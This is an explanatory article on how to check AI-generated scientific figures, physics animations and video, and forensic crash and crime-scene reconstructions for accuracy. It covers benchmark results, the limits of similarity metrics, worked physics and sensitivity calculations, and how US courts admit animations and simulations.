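*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* tested some of those models in April 2026 on 1,300 illustrations from natural-science papers. It separates content the request requires from useful extras in the published figure, and treats everything else as unsupported. This is fairer than counting every addition as an invention, though a true detail missing from the published figure would still count against the generated image.

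| Image model | Required parts | Required relations | Required text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

These models usually drew the right things but often failed to connect or label them correctly. GPT Image 2 included more of the required content than the other models, but on average about half of the text in its pictures matched neither the request nor the published figure.

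Nano Banana Pro scores 0.33 for text on the stricter benchmark but 90% in *SciIR*. The stricter benchmark requires the exact wording of about 12 to 22 labels per figure, and also checks that each label is readable and attached to the right part. Ma and colleagues' requests in *SciIR* keep only the text that the picture needs. The two tests also use different judge models. A claim that an image model is "90% accurate" therefore means little unless readers know what questions were used to score it.

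### Why image-similarity scores reward resemblance

Researchers have long rated image models with automatic scores that need no claim list. One such score, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real images. It doesn't compare each picture with its own record, so a set of realistic diagrams could score well even if every arrow pointed the wrong way.

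CLIP similarity uses an AI model to convert pictures and text into lists of numbers, then measures how close two lists are. It can detect that a picture and a request are both about heat pumps, but it is much less sensitive to how the parts connect. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch.

SSIM can give a diagram with a reversed arrow a higher score than a correct diagram with a different layout. Suppose an arrowhead fits in a square of 20 by 20 pixels, in an image of 1,024 by 1,024. Moving it to the other end of its line changes at most 800 of 1,048,576 pixels, or 0.08%, so the faulty diagram would look almost identical to the reference. A correct diagram with its boxes arranged differently would differ from the reference in far more places and get a lower score.

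*IGenBench* compared such scores with its question results. The image models Nano Banana Pro and Z-Image-Turbo had the same average CLIP similarity to the human-made infographics, 0.80, but Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of the questions and Z-Image-Turbo passed 35%. Another model, Image-01, tied for the highest SSIM but passed only 13%. Across 7,096 pictures, the rank correlation with the share of questions passed was 0.30 for CLIP similarity and 0.05 for SSIM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Ma and colleagues also found that a CLIP score correlated less closely with expert ratings (0.345) than their checklist did (0.692).

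Similarity can also inflate a combined score. In *SciFlow-Bench*, 30% of the overall score comes from image measures, which include CLIP similarity and another measure of visual resemblance. The older image model SDXL scored 0.013 for structure and almost nothing for text, but 0.271 on the image measures. These contributed 0.081 of its overall score of 0.087.

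## Checking animations and explainer videos

An animation of a heat pump can have correct labels in every frame and still show the refrigerant flowing backwards. A checker therefore has to test how the picture changes from one frame to the next, as well as what each frame contains.

### What motion adds to the claim list

The Moon has phases because people on Earth see more or less of its sunlit half, which always faces the Sun, as the Moon circles them. A clip explaining this has to show the phases in the right order, with the Moon moving in the right direction (anticlockwise, seen from above the North Pole). If the clip shows a steady orbit, each quarter of the cycle should also take about a quarter of the time.

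The clip also implies a cause for the Moon's phases. If it shows the Earth's shadow sliding across the Moon, many still frames may look acceptable, but viewers will learn a false explanation, because the Earth's shadow reaches the Moon only during a lunar eclipse.

Narration needs its own check because the words and the picture can each be correct but out of sync. The checker can make a timestamped transcript and note what the screen shows when the narrator makes each claim. For example, "Now the right half is bright" is wrong if the right half doesn't become bright until two seconds later.

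### Checking one state at a time

The checker picks the animation's start, its end and the moments around each important event, then writes down what a correct picture would show at each one. The table shows this for the Moon as seen from the Northern Hemisphere.

| Moment | Moon's position | View from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| New moon | between the Earth and the Sun | dark |
| First quarter | a quarter of the way round | right half bright |
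| Full moon | on the far side of the Earth from the Sun | all bright |
| Last quarter | three quarters of the way round | left half bright |

Whether a checker catches a mistake can depend on which moments of the animation they check. If the Moon orbits the wrong way, the new moon and full moon still look correct, so a checker who looks only at those two would miss the mistake. It is visible at the half moons, because the left half is bright first.

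The frames also have to be close enough together to catch short events. If code draws the animation, the checker can have the program print every object's position in each frame, then read the order and timing from the numbers. A video model generates pixels directly, so a person or tracking software has to find the objects first.

*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested code-drawn animations against lists of expected states. One list, for a charged particle inside a dome, requires the particle to start at the base, spiral upwards and visibly slow down. A judge model marked each item on the list true or false for each video, and the video passed only if every item was true. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the best of ten models from 2025, produced a playable video 80% of the time but passed only 21.5%. The judge agreed with people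 on 87.8% of verdicts. This method tests only what a viewer could notice, so a particle that slows down at the wrong rate would still pass.

### Quantities that must stay constant

Some facts must hold in every frame. For example, the bright half of the Moon always faces the Sun, and the heat pump's energy figures should always add up. The checker measures the relevant quantity in several frames and tests whether it varies by more than a tolerance set in advance.

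Suppose an animation shows two open tanks joined by a thin pipe with a closed valve. One has a base of 20 cm² and is filled with water to a height of 12 cm. The other has a base of 10 cm² and is filled to 6 cm. When the valve opens, water flows until the levels match.

Total water = 20 × 12 + 10 × 6 = 300 cm³

Final level = 300 ÷ (20 + 10) = 10 cm

If both levels settle at 8 cm, the ending looks right because the levels are equal, but a fifth of the water has vanished. The same calculation can check earlier frames. When the level in the first tank has dropped to 11 cm, the level in the second should have risen to 8 cm. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) includes the final-level calculation in its tests of AI-generated video.

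The claim list should say whether a quantity stays constant. An ordinary bouncing ball loses height with each bounce, so an animation in which it always returns to the same height would be wrong.

### Animations drawn with Manim

Many AI systems draw educational animations with Manim, a Python library that Grant Sanderson created for the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. *ManiBench* (Oli, 2026) uses 12 problems based on the channel's videos to test for two kinds of failure. In a "syntactic hallucination", the program calls a Manim function that doesn't exist or belongs to another version. In "visual-logic drift", the program runs but the animation leaves out an event, gets the order or timing wrong, or hides a cause. For example, an animation about training an AI model might show the model's error falling before the adjustment that reduces it.

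The table shows five of the nine models. Alignment is meant to be the share of required events that appear at the right time, weighted by importance. If three events have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 and only the second comes at the wrong time, alignment is 1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6. Coverage is the share of expected teaching elements, such as formulas, labels and displayed numbers, that appear.

| Model | Programs that ran | Version errors | Alignment | Coverage |
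|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67% | 8% | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 0% | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Llama 3.1 8B has a perfect alignment score even though only one of its 12 programs ran, because Oli estimated alignment and coverage by searching the code for keywords, without looking at the video. He calls the results lower-bound estimates, but they can also be too high. A program can mention an idea without animating it correctly, so none of the four scores measures factual correctness.

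In *ManimCode*, Liang and Liao (2026) trained a small model to check and correct its own animations. The model writes a program, runs it and reviews eight frames of the video. A separate layout checker reports overlapping text and objects outside the frame. The model then revises the program, making up to 10 attempts, and keeps the version it scored highest. To get training examples, Liang and Liao ran a larger model through the same loop, which produced 24,034 finished animations along with the errors, criticisms and corrections behind them. They then trained the small model further on fixing its own mistakes.

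On 500 test requests, the trained model produced a working video 96.6% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the untrained model using the same loop. The average quality score that a judge model gave the working videos rose from 2.48 to 2.94 out of 5.

That quality score says little about whether the videos are correct. Half of it is for presentation, and the other half is the average of three content ratings, only one of which is correctness. Correctness therefore makes up a sixth of the score. A video with the lowest rating for correctness, 1, and a perfect 5 for everything else would get:

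Content = (5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3.67

Quality = (3.67 + 5) ÷ 2 = 4.33

Liang and Liao don't report the correctness rating separately. In one of their examples, the model corrected a wrong sum in the explanation, but the judge gave the video 3.00 both before and after. The judge also receives only two frames per second, so it could miss half a second of a ball's fall between frames.

To compare the judge with human opinion, a member of the team watched 98 pairs of videos without knowing which system had made them, and chose the one in each pair they would rather show to students. When both the person and the judge had a preference, they agreed 67% of the time. Agreement was 79% when the judge's scores differed by at least 0.5, but only 29% when they differed by less than 0.25. This is weak support for the score because only one person rated the videos, taking about 24 seconds per pair. The comparison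 also measures preference, and someone can prefer a video without noticing that it is wrong.

### Errors in longer explanations

An early mistake can spread further in a longer video. *PhysicsSolutionAgent* (Thole, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explains physics problems in narrated videos of up to six minutes. A model first solves the problem in text. The system then assumes that solution is correct when it plans the scenes, writes the narration and draws the animation, so a wrong solution can produce a video that is consistent but wrong. A checker should solve the problem independently before watching.

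The system completed all 32 test videos, and their average automated score was 3.8 out of 5. Visual quality makes up 60% of that score and the solution only 5%. Numerical accuracy is one of five equal parts of the solution score, so it counts for 1% of the total, and a video with completely wrong numbers could lose as little as 0.05 points.

Repetition and wordiness were the most common problems, recorded 36 times, followed by faults in the graphics, at 18. The system reviews its own work from three screenshots per scene, and Thole and colleagues acknowledge that these can't show whether the motion is smooth or the narration is in time with the picture.

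*TheoremExplainAgent* (2025), a similar system for explaining theorems, also had trouble with layout. But its videos exposed flaws in reasoning that were often missed in text. An animation has to show something on the screen even for a step that a written proof could skip with a vague phrase.

Finishing a video is much easier than making it accurate. When Liang and Liao used their trained model to draw the scenes for *TheoremExplainAgent*, the number of finished videos rose from 53 to all 239. That count doesn't measure how many videos explained their theorem correctly.

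### A falling ball

With a video model, there is no program to inspect, so the checker has to measure the motion. Suppose a video shows a ball falling from rest beside a metre ruler, at 24 frames per second. Twelve frames take half a second. Ignoring air resistance, the distance fallen is half of gravity times the square of the time:

Expected distance = ½ × 9.81 × 0.5² = 1.23 m

If the ball falls only 0.60 m, the same formula gives the gravity that the video implies:

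Implied gravity = 2 × 0.60 ÷ 0.5² = 4.8 m/s²

This is about half the true value. The checker could easily misjudge when the fall began, because a real ball falls only 9 mm in the first frame. But a one-frame error can't explain the result, because the implied gravity would be 5.7 m/s² if the fall took 11 frames and 4.1 m/s² if it took 13.

The calculation assumes that the ruler gives the right scale and that the video plays at normal speed. If the ruler is closer to the camera than the ball is, it looks too long and the fall seems too short. Slow motion would also explain the result. A real ball falls 0.60 m in 0.35 seconds, so real footage played at 70% speed would look the same.

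The checker can avoid both assumptions by comparing two moments in the same fall. Distance grows with the square of time, so the ball should fall four times as far in 12 frames as in 6. If it has fallen 0.15 m after 6 frames and 0.60 m after 12, the ratio is right, and the low gravity could be due to the scale or the playback speed. If it has fallen 0.30 m after 6 frames and 0.60 m after 12, it is moving at a constant speed, which a wrong scale or steady slow motion can't explain.

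The ratio test is still accurate only if the ball stays at the same distance from the camera. Cui and colleagues calculate that if this distance grows from 1.10 to 1.20 units between the two measurements, a true ratio of 4 is measured as 3.67.

*VideoGen-Agent* (2026) uses a similar test. It tracks the ball and passes the video if the ball's acceleration is above zero and constant to within 10%, so a ball falling at half normal gravity would pass. This is reasonable when nobody knows the scale.

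### How well video models obey physical laws

In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave six video models the first frame of a scene with a ball at a known height. The gravity implied by the ball's fall averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 m/s², depending on the model, which is close to the Moon's 1.6. Google's Veo 3 came closest to Earth's 9.8, at 2.27, but its average fell to 1.63 when the request stated the ball's height and size.

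The researchers then checked whether the models were simply producing slow motion. They estimated each model's average slowdown from 30 clips and corrected another 45 by that amount. Veo 3's average rose to 9.39 m/s², which is nearly right, but individual clips ranged from 1.26 to 29.11. *Foresight at the Event Boundary* (2026) also found that an average close to true gravity can hide large differences between clips. A checker should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

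Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested generated videos of two identical balls dropped at the same moment from different heights. Both balls should fall the same distance in the same time, whatever the scale or playback speed. In Veo 3's videos, the higher ball took an average of 6.7 frames longer, which is more than a quarter of a second.

Such comparisons work for other laws too. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, tested six video models on eight kinds of motion, including pendulums, springs and collisions. Most of the scores compare two quantities that should be equal:

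Score = 1 − difference ÷ sum

If two blocks should reach the bottom of a ramp together but take 20 and 30 frames, the score is 1 − 10 ÷ 50 = 0.80. None of the six video models averaged more than 0.42, although all of them scored about 0.8 on a popular test of visual quality. Judge models were a poor substitute for measurement, since the best of four correctly classified whether a video obeyed the physical law 66% of the time, and the other three were right 50 to 55% of the time.

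*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) covered a wider range of physics, with 40 tasks and 1,280 videos from eight models. A judge model checks whether the objects stay consistent, and software measures the motion. Consistency makes up 15% of the score and physics 85%. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.9.

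The results varied between tasks. Every model scored at least 93 on connected vessels of water. Free-fall clips averaged only 26.6, although all of them passed the consistency check. Since consistency contributed 12 to 15 of those points, the physics score was about 14 to 17 out of 100. Measurement error probably isn't the main reason for the low free-fall scores, because the same software gave simple animations with correct physics an average of 97.5. Those animations may have been easier to track than realistic video, though.

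Cui and colleagues tested some of the same models in November 2026 and separated broad behaviour from exact quantities. For instance, they check whether a ball falls at all before measuring whether the distance it falls grows correctly. For most measurements, the score is the smaller of the measured and predicted ratios divided by the larger, so a ratio of 2 instead of 4 gets 0.5. The two commercial models averaged 0.76 on measurements of a single object and 0.67 on comparisons between objects.

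Their most worrying result for teaching is that objects in the same scene behaved more alike than the law predicts in about three quarters of the videos from MiniMax-H3 and Seedance 2.5. A lesson about why a long pendulum swings more slowly than a short one depends on showing that difference.

### Wrong motion that teaches correctly

A good teaching animation often breaks physical laws on purpose. The Moon clip compresses a month into a few seconds and draws the Moon much too close to the Earth. A ball shown at quarter speed falls as if gravity were 0.61 m/s², but it still falls four times as far in twice the time, so viewers can see it speeding up.

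Before watching, the checker can decide which features of the motion viewers should take literally. An object falling at constant speed is a serious mistake in a lesson about gravity, but it does no harm in a clip about how a vending machine sorts coins, because nobody is watching to learn how things fall. The clip does have to show the machine testing the coin's size and weight in the right order.

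Simplified motion can still give a false impression. An animation might light up the heat pump's compressor, condenser, expansion valve and evaporator one after another, although all four work at the same time. This makes the cycle easier to follow, but some viewers may conclude that the machine works in batches. A final shot of all four parts running together would correct that. Labels such as "slow motion" and "not to scale" help viewers interpret speed and distance, but showing a wrong direction or a false cause is still an error, even with a label.

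## Measuring a reconstruction against the evidence

An animation of a road accident can be consistent with the laws of motion and still show the crash incorrectly. Two cars could collide at a junction with many combinations of speed and timing, all of which might look natural on screen. The checker therefore has to find out which parts of the animation come from the evidence and how far that evidence could be wrong.

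### Labelling every element

The checker takes the inventory of what the animation shows and gives each item one of four labels.

| Element | Where it comes from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the junction | a survey of the site | measured |
| Blue car's speed before braking | the length of its skid mark and the grip of the road | calculated |
| Red car's failure to slow down | the second witness | testimony |
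| Blue car's driver turning to look | nothing in the file | invented |

A calculated element is only as reliable as its inputs. If a witness guessed the length of the skid mark, the speed calculated from it also needs the testimony label.

Movement needs labels too. *3-D Animations For Litigation of Highway Accidents* (Peterson, 1995) describes calculating the vehicles' positions at a few chosen moments, called key frames, and letting software work out the positions in between. Suppose the key frames mark the start and end of a three-second, 30 m skid. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers three quarters of the distance in the first half of the time, so it should be 22.5 m along after 1.5 seconds. Software that moves the car at a constant speed would put it at 15 m. The frames in between count as calculated only if the software uses the right equations.

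Peterson requires primary objects, such as the vehicles in the crash, to be roughly to scale and in the right place. Secondary objects are there to improve the presentation and needn't be accurate. An object's group depends on what is in dispute, so a hedge is secondary unless it could have blocked a driver's view.

A finished animation hides all these differences. *The use of computer generated imagery in legal proceedings* (Schofield, 2016) explains that animators cover objects in a virtual scene with photographs, so that a wall has the texture of real brick. A surveyed wall and an imaginary driver can then look equally real.

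One remedy is to make a second version that shows the labels. For example, measured objects could keep their full colour, while invented ones turn grey and anything from testimony carries the witness's name. The maker should also supply a written list of sources. *Documenting Scientific Visualizations and Computer Animations Used in Collision Reconstruction Presentations*, by Grimes, Dickerson and Smith, asks for enough documentation for others to duplicate the images, including the basis for the motion of every primary object.

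### How fast was the car going?

Suppose a car brakes hard on a level road, leaves a 30 m skid mark and stops. Friction has used up all its energy of motion, so ½mv² = μmgd, where m is the car's mass, v its speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and d the length of the skid. The friction coefficient, μ, describes how well the tyres grip the road. The mass cancels out:

v = √(2μgd)

If nobody tested the road, the investigator might only know that μ was between 0.6 and 0.8.

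Lowest speed = √(2 × 0.6 × 9.81 × 30) = 18.8 m/s = 68 km/h

Highest speed = √(2 × 0.8 × 9.81 × 30) = 21.7 m/s = 78 km/h

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs within their plausible ranges to see how much the result changes. The table starts from a friction coefficient of 0.7 and a skid of 30 m, which give a speed of 73 km/h.

| What changes | Range | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.6 to 0.8 | 68 to 78 km/h |
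| Length of the skid | 29 to 31 m | 72 to 74 km/h |
| Both | as above | 67 to 79 km/h |

Friction matters much more than the length of the skid mark, so the investigator would learn more from testing the road surface than from measuring the mark again. The analysis can also show what would change the conclusion. If the speed limit was 70 km/h, the driver was speeding only if the friction was above 0.64.

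The investigator should question the formula's assumptions as well as its inputs. If the car was still doing 30 km/h when it hit something at the end of the skid, its original speed was √(73² + 30²) = 79 km/h, even with a friction coefficient of 0.7.

An animation of the car at 73 km/h hides the range of possible speeds. It shows a driver breaking the speed limit, although the evidence also fits one who was just within it. A caption giving the range helps, but rendering both ends and showing them side by side is better. Each version needs its own friction value, because with a friction of 0.6, a car travelling at 78 km/h would skid for 40 m and overshoot the real mark. Two seconds before braking, the car is 38 m from the start of the mark in the slow version and 43 m in the fast one, which could affect whether another driver was able to see it.

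### Testing the method on known cases

Sensitivity analysis can't show whether a method works in practice, so the checker also needs cases with known answers. Engineers can crash cars at a recorded speed and give the person doing the reconstruction only the skid marks, damage and photographs. A laser scan can supply the true dimensions of a room, and footage of a car with a recorded speed can test methods that work from video.

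Whoever does the reconstruction shouldn't know the answer in advance. The results should include the average error, the spread of the errors, and how often the method's stated range contains the true value.

*ForeSpeed* (Iuliani, Sawyer and colleagues, 2025) tested a conventional method of estimating vehicle speed on 269 clips from security cameras. A person corrected the lens distortion and used a rectangle of known size on the road to turn the picture into a flat map. They then marked where the tyres touched the road at two moments and divided the distance between the marks by the time elapsed. The estimates averaged 0.96 mph too low, and about 85% were within 2 mph of the true speed.

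The stated uncertainty was usually a few mph when the truck drove across the camera's view. It exceeded 12 mph in some clips where the truck drove towards or away from the camera, although the actual errors were no larger on average.

These results are encouraging but limited. The clips show 14 passes by one truck, and most of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. Every pass was at 29 to 31 mph, so someone who answered "30" without watching would have been within 1 mph every time. The software was within 1 mph in 61% of clips from one viewpoint and 71% from the other. A good test needs a wide range of speeds, especially if an AI model might default to a typical one.

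Iuliani and colleagues also describe an exercise run by the Netherlands Forensic Institute, in which a car travelled at 81 km/h. Their method gave 82.5 ± 8.5 and 84.4 ± 8.8 km/h in two measurements, each from five video frames. With only the first two frames, the uncertainty grew to ±26 and ±32 km/h.

Their formula for the uncertainty shows why. It adds the percentage error in distance to the percentage error in time. At 15 frames per second, a car doing 81 km/h moves 1.5 m between frames. Suppose the distance could be wrong by 25 cm and the time by 0.01 seconds:

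Two frames: 0.25 ÷ 1.5 + 0.01 ÷ 0.067 = 32%, or ±26 km/h

Five frames: 0.25 ÷ 6 + 0.01 ÷ 0.267 = 8%, or ±6 km/h

Lawyers have started to use AI models for this work. Harris (2026), in *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, describes giving Claude three security videos of a car hitting and killing a pedestrian. Claude broke the footage into ten frames per second and estimated the car's speed at several points before the crash. Estimates of speed at particular points are the most uncertain because they depend on short stretches of video. Harris doesn't report testing Claude on footage of a car moving at a known speed, so the size of its errors is unknown. The lawyers could measure these errors by driving a car past the same cameras at several recorded speeds and giving Claude that footage with the same instructions.

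### 3D scenes from photographs

*Accuracy of Three-Dimensional Gaussian Splatting for Virtual Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Cho and Woo, 2026) tested an AI method that represents a scene as millions of soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce a set of photographs. Photographs alone don't show how big a room is, so the researchers measured a TV stand and rescaled the scene to fit it. They then compared the sizes of 13 other objects in the reconstruction of a mock crime scene with measurements of the real objects, mostly made by tape measure. The average errors were 3.6 mm in width, 1.7 mm in length and 3.1 mm in height.

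That is accurate enough for furniture but not for every kind of evidence. For stains and other small marks, Cho and Woo found an average error of 2.5 mm in width, or about 10%. Analysts estimate the angle at which a drop of blood hit a surface by dividing the stain's width by its length, which gives the sine of the angle. A stain 5 mm wide and 10 mm long gives 30 degrees, but if the width is measured as 2.5 mm too large, the result is 49 degrees. Reflections also blurred or hid some bloodstains on the glass walls.

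Small errors can grow in a shooting reconstruction too. Suppose an investigator traces a bullet's path back through two holes 10 cm apart. If one hole is 3 mm out of place, the line will be off by about 15 cm at a distance of 5 m.

Cho and Woo tested the sizes of objects, whereas reconstructing a shooting often depends on the distances between them. They also had to stretch the scene by slightly different amounts in each direction, and the largest and smallest amounts differed by about 2%. A single scale for the whole scene could therefore have left errors of around 4 cm over a distance of 2 m. If the software had distorted the TV stand, the stretching would have spread that distortion through the whole room.

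A reconstruction can look convincing, but its accuracy is unknown without real measurements to check it against. *A forensic evaluation framework for egocentric foundation models* (Onwubiko, Bano and Moreno-García, 2026) describes a test in which someone walked through four staged crime scenes wearing a head-mounted camera, and an AI model built a 3D version of each room. The model also made 39,529 predictions about the objects in the rooms. The researchers had no reference scan, and they accept that their figures can't establish accuracy. The model also had no category for bloodstains or fingerprints, so a list of the objects it found would omit them even if the room were full of them.

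The best-looking method may not be the most accurate. *A Comparative Evaluation of Geometric Accuracy in NeRF and Gaussian Splatting* (2026) found that the 2DGS method had one of the smallest surface errors but left gaps in its models. SVRaster and Nerfacto produced the most visually plausible results and balanced accuracy and completeness better, a balance that suits robot navigation. When a reconstruction is used as evidence, though, a gap is useful because it shows where information is missing.

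### Crashes rebuilt from written reports

*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) turns official US crash reports into simulations for testing self-driving cars. The software takes the location, speeds and points of impact from the report and downloads a map of the road. The reports don't specify where each vehicle started, so a language model infers this by working backwards from the crash. The software checks that the starting points are on the road and that the vehicles face the right way. These checks make the starting positions plausible, but the positions are still invented details.

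Salsabil and Elbaum started with 100 randomly chosen reports. The software rejected 35, mainly because it couldn't handle bridges and tunnels or because the report had incomplete or inconsistent data. Another 13 simulations didn't produce a collision, which left 52 successes.

To count as a success, a simulated crash had to happen within 5 m of the reported location. That is wider than a traffic lane, so a simulation could put a car on the wrong side of the road and still count as a success. This matters because 23 of the 52 crashes were head-on collisions. The software also steers both vehicles towards the reported location, so a success is weak evidence of how the real crash happened.

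The point of impact on each vehicle, described as a position on a clock face, could be off by up to two hours in either direction. Five of the 12 positions would pass, so random choices for both vehicles would pass about 17% of the time (5/12 × 5/12). Finally, each vehicle's movement (turning left, turning right or going straight) had to match the report.

Salsabil and Elbaum allowed this much leeway because reports often omit last-second manoeuvres. These limits are reasonable for presenting a self-driving car with a realistic hazard, but far too loose for showing who caused a particular crash.

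The software can also misread the report. According to *AccidentSim* (2025), an earlier system called SoVAR identified the type of crash correctly 91% of the time but the drivers' actions only 76% of the time. A simulation based on a misread report would contain a hidden data error.

### Choices that measurements miss

Every position and speed in an animation can be right while the camera, lighting or figures give a false impression.

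Peterson was hired by the lawyer for a girl whose bicycle was hit by a car. The driver behind the car said that the bicycle had turned almost sideways just before the impact. Peterson calculated a much smaller angle and animated the same seven seconds from several viewpoints. From the witness's position, the car in front hid most of the impact. This was a good use of viewpoint because it tested whether the witness could have seen what she described. But the result depended on where Peterson had placed the cars, so a checker should move them within their range of uncertainty and see whether the impact is still hidden. The defendant's settlement offer rose from nothing to $90,000 within a day of the showing, which suggests that the animation was persuasive but not that it was accurate.

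Lighting needs a similar test. If an animator brightens a night scene to show a pedestrian, viewers may assume that the driver could see the pedestrian too. Investigators can place a dummy in similar clothing at the site, at the same time of night, and record the distance at which it becomes visible. The pedestrian in the animation should become visible at about the same distance.

A driver's face in a reconstruction is usually invented. Raised eyebrows suggest that the driver noticed the danger, and a blank stare suggests inattention, so a figure without a face is safer. A three-second skid lasts 12 seconds at quarter speed, which can make it look as though the driver had plenty of time to react. The maker should also show the event at normal speed and keep a clock on screen in both versions.

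If it's unclear whether one of these choices matters, the checker can render the scene both ways and see whether the conclusion about any material claim changes.

### Why AI enhancement is a reconstruction

Investigators sometimes use AI software to enlarge and sharpen blurry footage. The software adds some detail that the camera did not record, though the result looks like a clearer view of the original footage.

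Ordinary enlargement also adds pixels. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022), guidance from a US working group on digital evidence, describes several standard methods. One copies the nearest pixel, and another calculates each new pixel from its four neighbours. These methods can make an image easier to examine but don't add detail that was missing from the recording. Generative AI tools instead predict the missing detail from patterns in their training images, as Resch explains in *When AI Invents the Pixels*.

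An AI model can't recover what the camera lost, because different scenes can produce the same recording. Suppose a camera records one pixel with a brightness of 100 where a sharper camera would have recorded four. Those four might all have been 100, or they might have been 0, 200, 0 and 200. Both sets average 100, so that pixel alone can't show which is right. Neighbouring pixels and other frames may narrow the possibilities, but where they don't, the model can only choose something plausible. It might turn a smudge on a number plate into a crisp 8 when the real character was a 3.

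Resch also describes a mathematical result from 2024 that the uncertainty of such a tool must increase as its pictures become more realistic. If a digit on the number plate is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8, a blur that could be either conveys the doubt, while a sharp picture has to show one of them and will be wrong half the time.

In the murder case *State v. Puloka*, AI software increased the number of pixels in a phone video about 16 times, so roughly 15 of every 16 pixels were new. Ordinary enlargement to the same size would add just as many, so the stronger objection is that the new detail came partly from other images. A forensic analyst also testified that the software had removed information that was in the original.

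SWGDE urges caution with machine-learning methods because it can be hard to identify what they did to an image and to repeat the steps accurately. Its older *Image Processing Guidelines* (2015) accept changes to an image if the examiner keeps the original, documents the steps and presents the result as processed. They also warn that information totally lost "cannot be replaced".

The checker should treat any detail that appears only in the enhanced footage as invented unless other evidence supports it. To test the software, they can film known number plates, reduce the footage to the same poor quality as the original, enhance it and count the correct characters. They can also run the software several times on the real footage. If an 8 becomes a 3 on the second run, the recording doesn't show which is correct, but getting an 8 every time doesn't prove that the plate had one.

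## How courts test animations and AI-made visuals

American courts were ruling on computer animations long before AI systems could make them. A trial judge decides whether the jury may see an animation and for what purpose, but doesn't certify that it is true. The jurors decide how much of it to believe.

### Animations and simulations

In American law, an animation illustrates a witness's testimony, whereas a simulation shows a conclusion that software has calculated. If an investigator works out that a car was travelling at 73 km/h and an artist draws it moving at that speed, the video is an animation, because the speed comes from the investigator. If software calculates how two cars collided from the skid marks, the damage and the cars' weights, a video of its output is a simulation. The two videos may look identical, so the judge has to find out how each was made.

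| | Animation | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | to illustrate testimony | to prove something by calculation |
| What the party offering it must show | it depicts the testimony fairly and accurately | the method is reliable and suits the facts |
| How the other side can attack it | it doesn't match the testimony, or the testimony is wrong | the data, assumptions or method are wrong |

An animation has to match the testimony, which may be wrong. If one expert puts a car's speed at 68 km/h and another at 78, each side could show its own animation, and both could be fair and accurate in the legal sense.

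Simulations face a harder test because the jury may rely on the calculation itself. California and Washington require that a new scientific method be generally accepted by experts in the field. Federal courts treat that acceptance as one factor among several.

A judge can exclude either kind if the risk of unfair prejudice outweighs its value. Prejudice is unfair if, for example, it makes jurors decide out of pity or anger, but not merely because the evidence hurts one side's case.

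Some videos don't fit neatly into either category, animation or simulation. An expert can vouch for the key frames of a crash animation, but software generates the movement between them. A crash generated by a video model is even harder to classify. The model produces the cars' movements, including how they spin and where they stop, so it supplies conclusions, as a simulation does. But it doesn't use stated equations that an expert could test, and no witness has described those movements. A party could use the video as an animation only if a witness checked every movement and adopted it as part of their own account.

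### The federal rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence govern trials in federal courts, and many states have similar rules. Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. Because the dangers must outweigh that value substantially, the jury will usually see the animation in a close case.

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, including an expert's use of a simulation. The party calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

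- The expert's knowledge will help the jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The expert has applied them reliably to the case.

The judge must be persuaded that these points are "more likely than not" true, but that doesn't mean a method that is right 51% of the time is good enough. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors that can help a judge assess a method, including whether anyone has tested it and its known or potential error rate.

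Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers illustrative aids, such as a diagram or animation that helps jurors follow testimony. The judge weighs how much the aid helps jurors understand against much the same dangers as in Rule 403. An illustrative aid is not evidence, and jurors can't have it during deliberations unless all the parties agree or the judge finds good cause. The parties must put a copy in the court record when practicable, so an appeals court can see what the jury saw.

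A chart can be an illustrative aid or evidence. If the bakery's accountant has already explained the four quarterly totals, a bar chart of them is an aid. If the accounts fill thousands of pages, the bakery could offer a chart as evidence of what they contain. Rule 1006 then requires the bakery to give the other side access to the underlying records, which would let them discover that December was missing.

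### Two animations that juries saw

*People v. Duenas*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2012, is a leading case on the difference between animations and simulations. Enrique Duenas shot and killed sheriff's deputy Michael Hoenig in 1997. At his murder trial, the prosecution showed a computer animation of its theory of the shooting, based on its experts' reconstruction. Duenas objected that the animation was speculative and unfairly prejudicial.

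The court upheld the trial judge's decision to admit the animation. Because it illustrated the experts' opinions, the prosecution had to show that it represented those opinions fairly and accurately. The prosecution didn't have to prove that the drawing software was a generally accepted scientific method. Duenas could still argue that the experts were wrong, but that was for the jury to decide.

Appeals courts usually uphold a trial judge's decision about admitting an animation when it falls within reasonable limits, even if another judge might have decided differently. The ruling in *Duenas* therefore doesn't establish that every movement in the animation was accurate.

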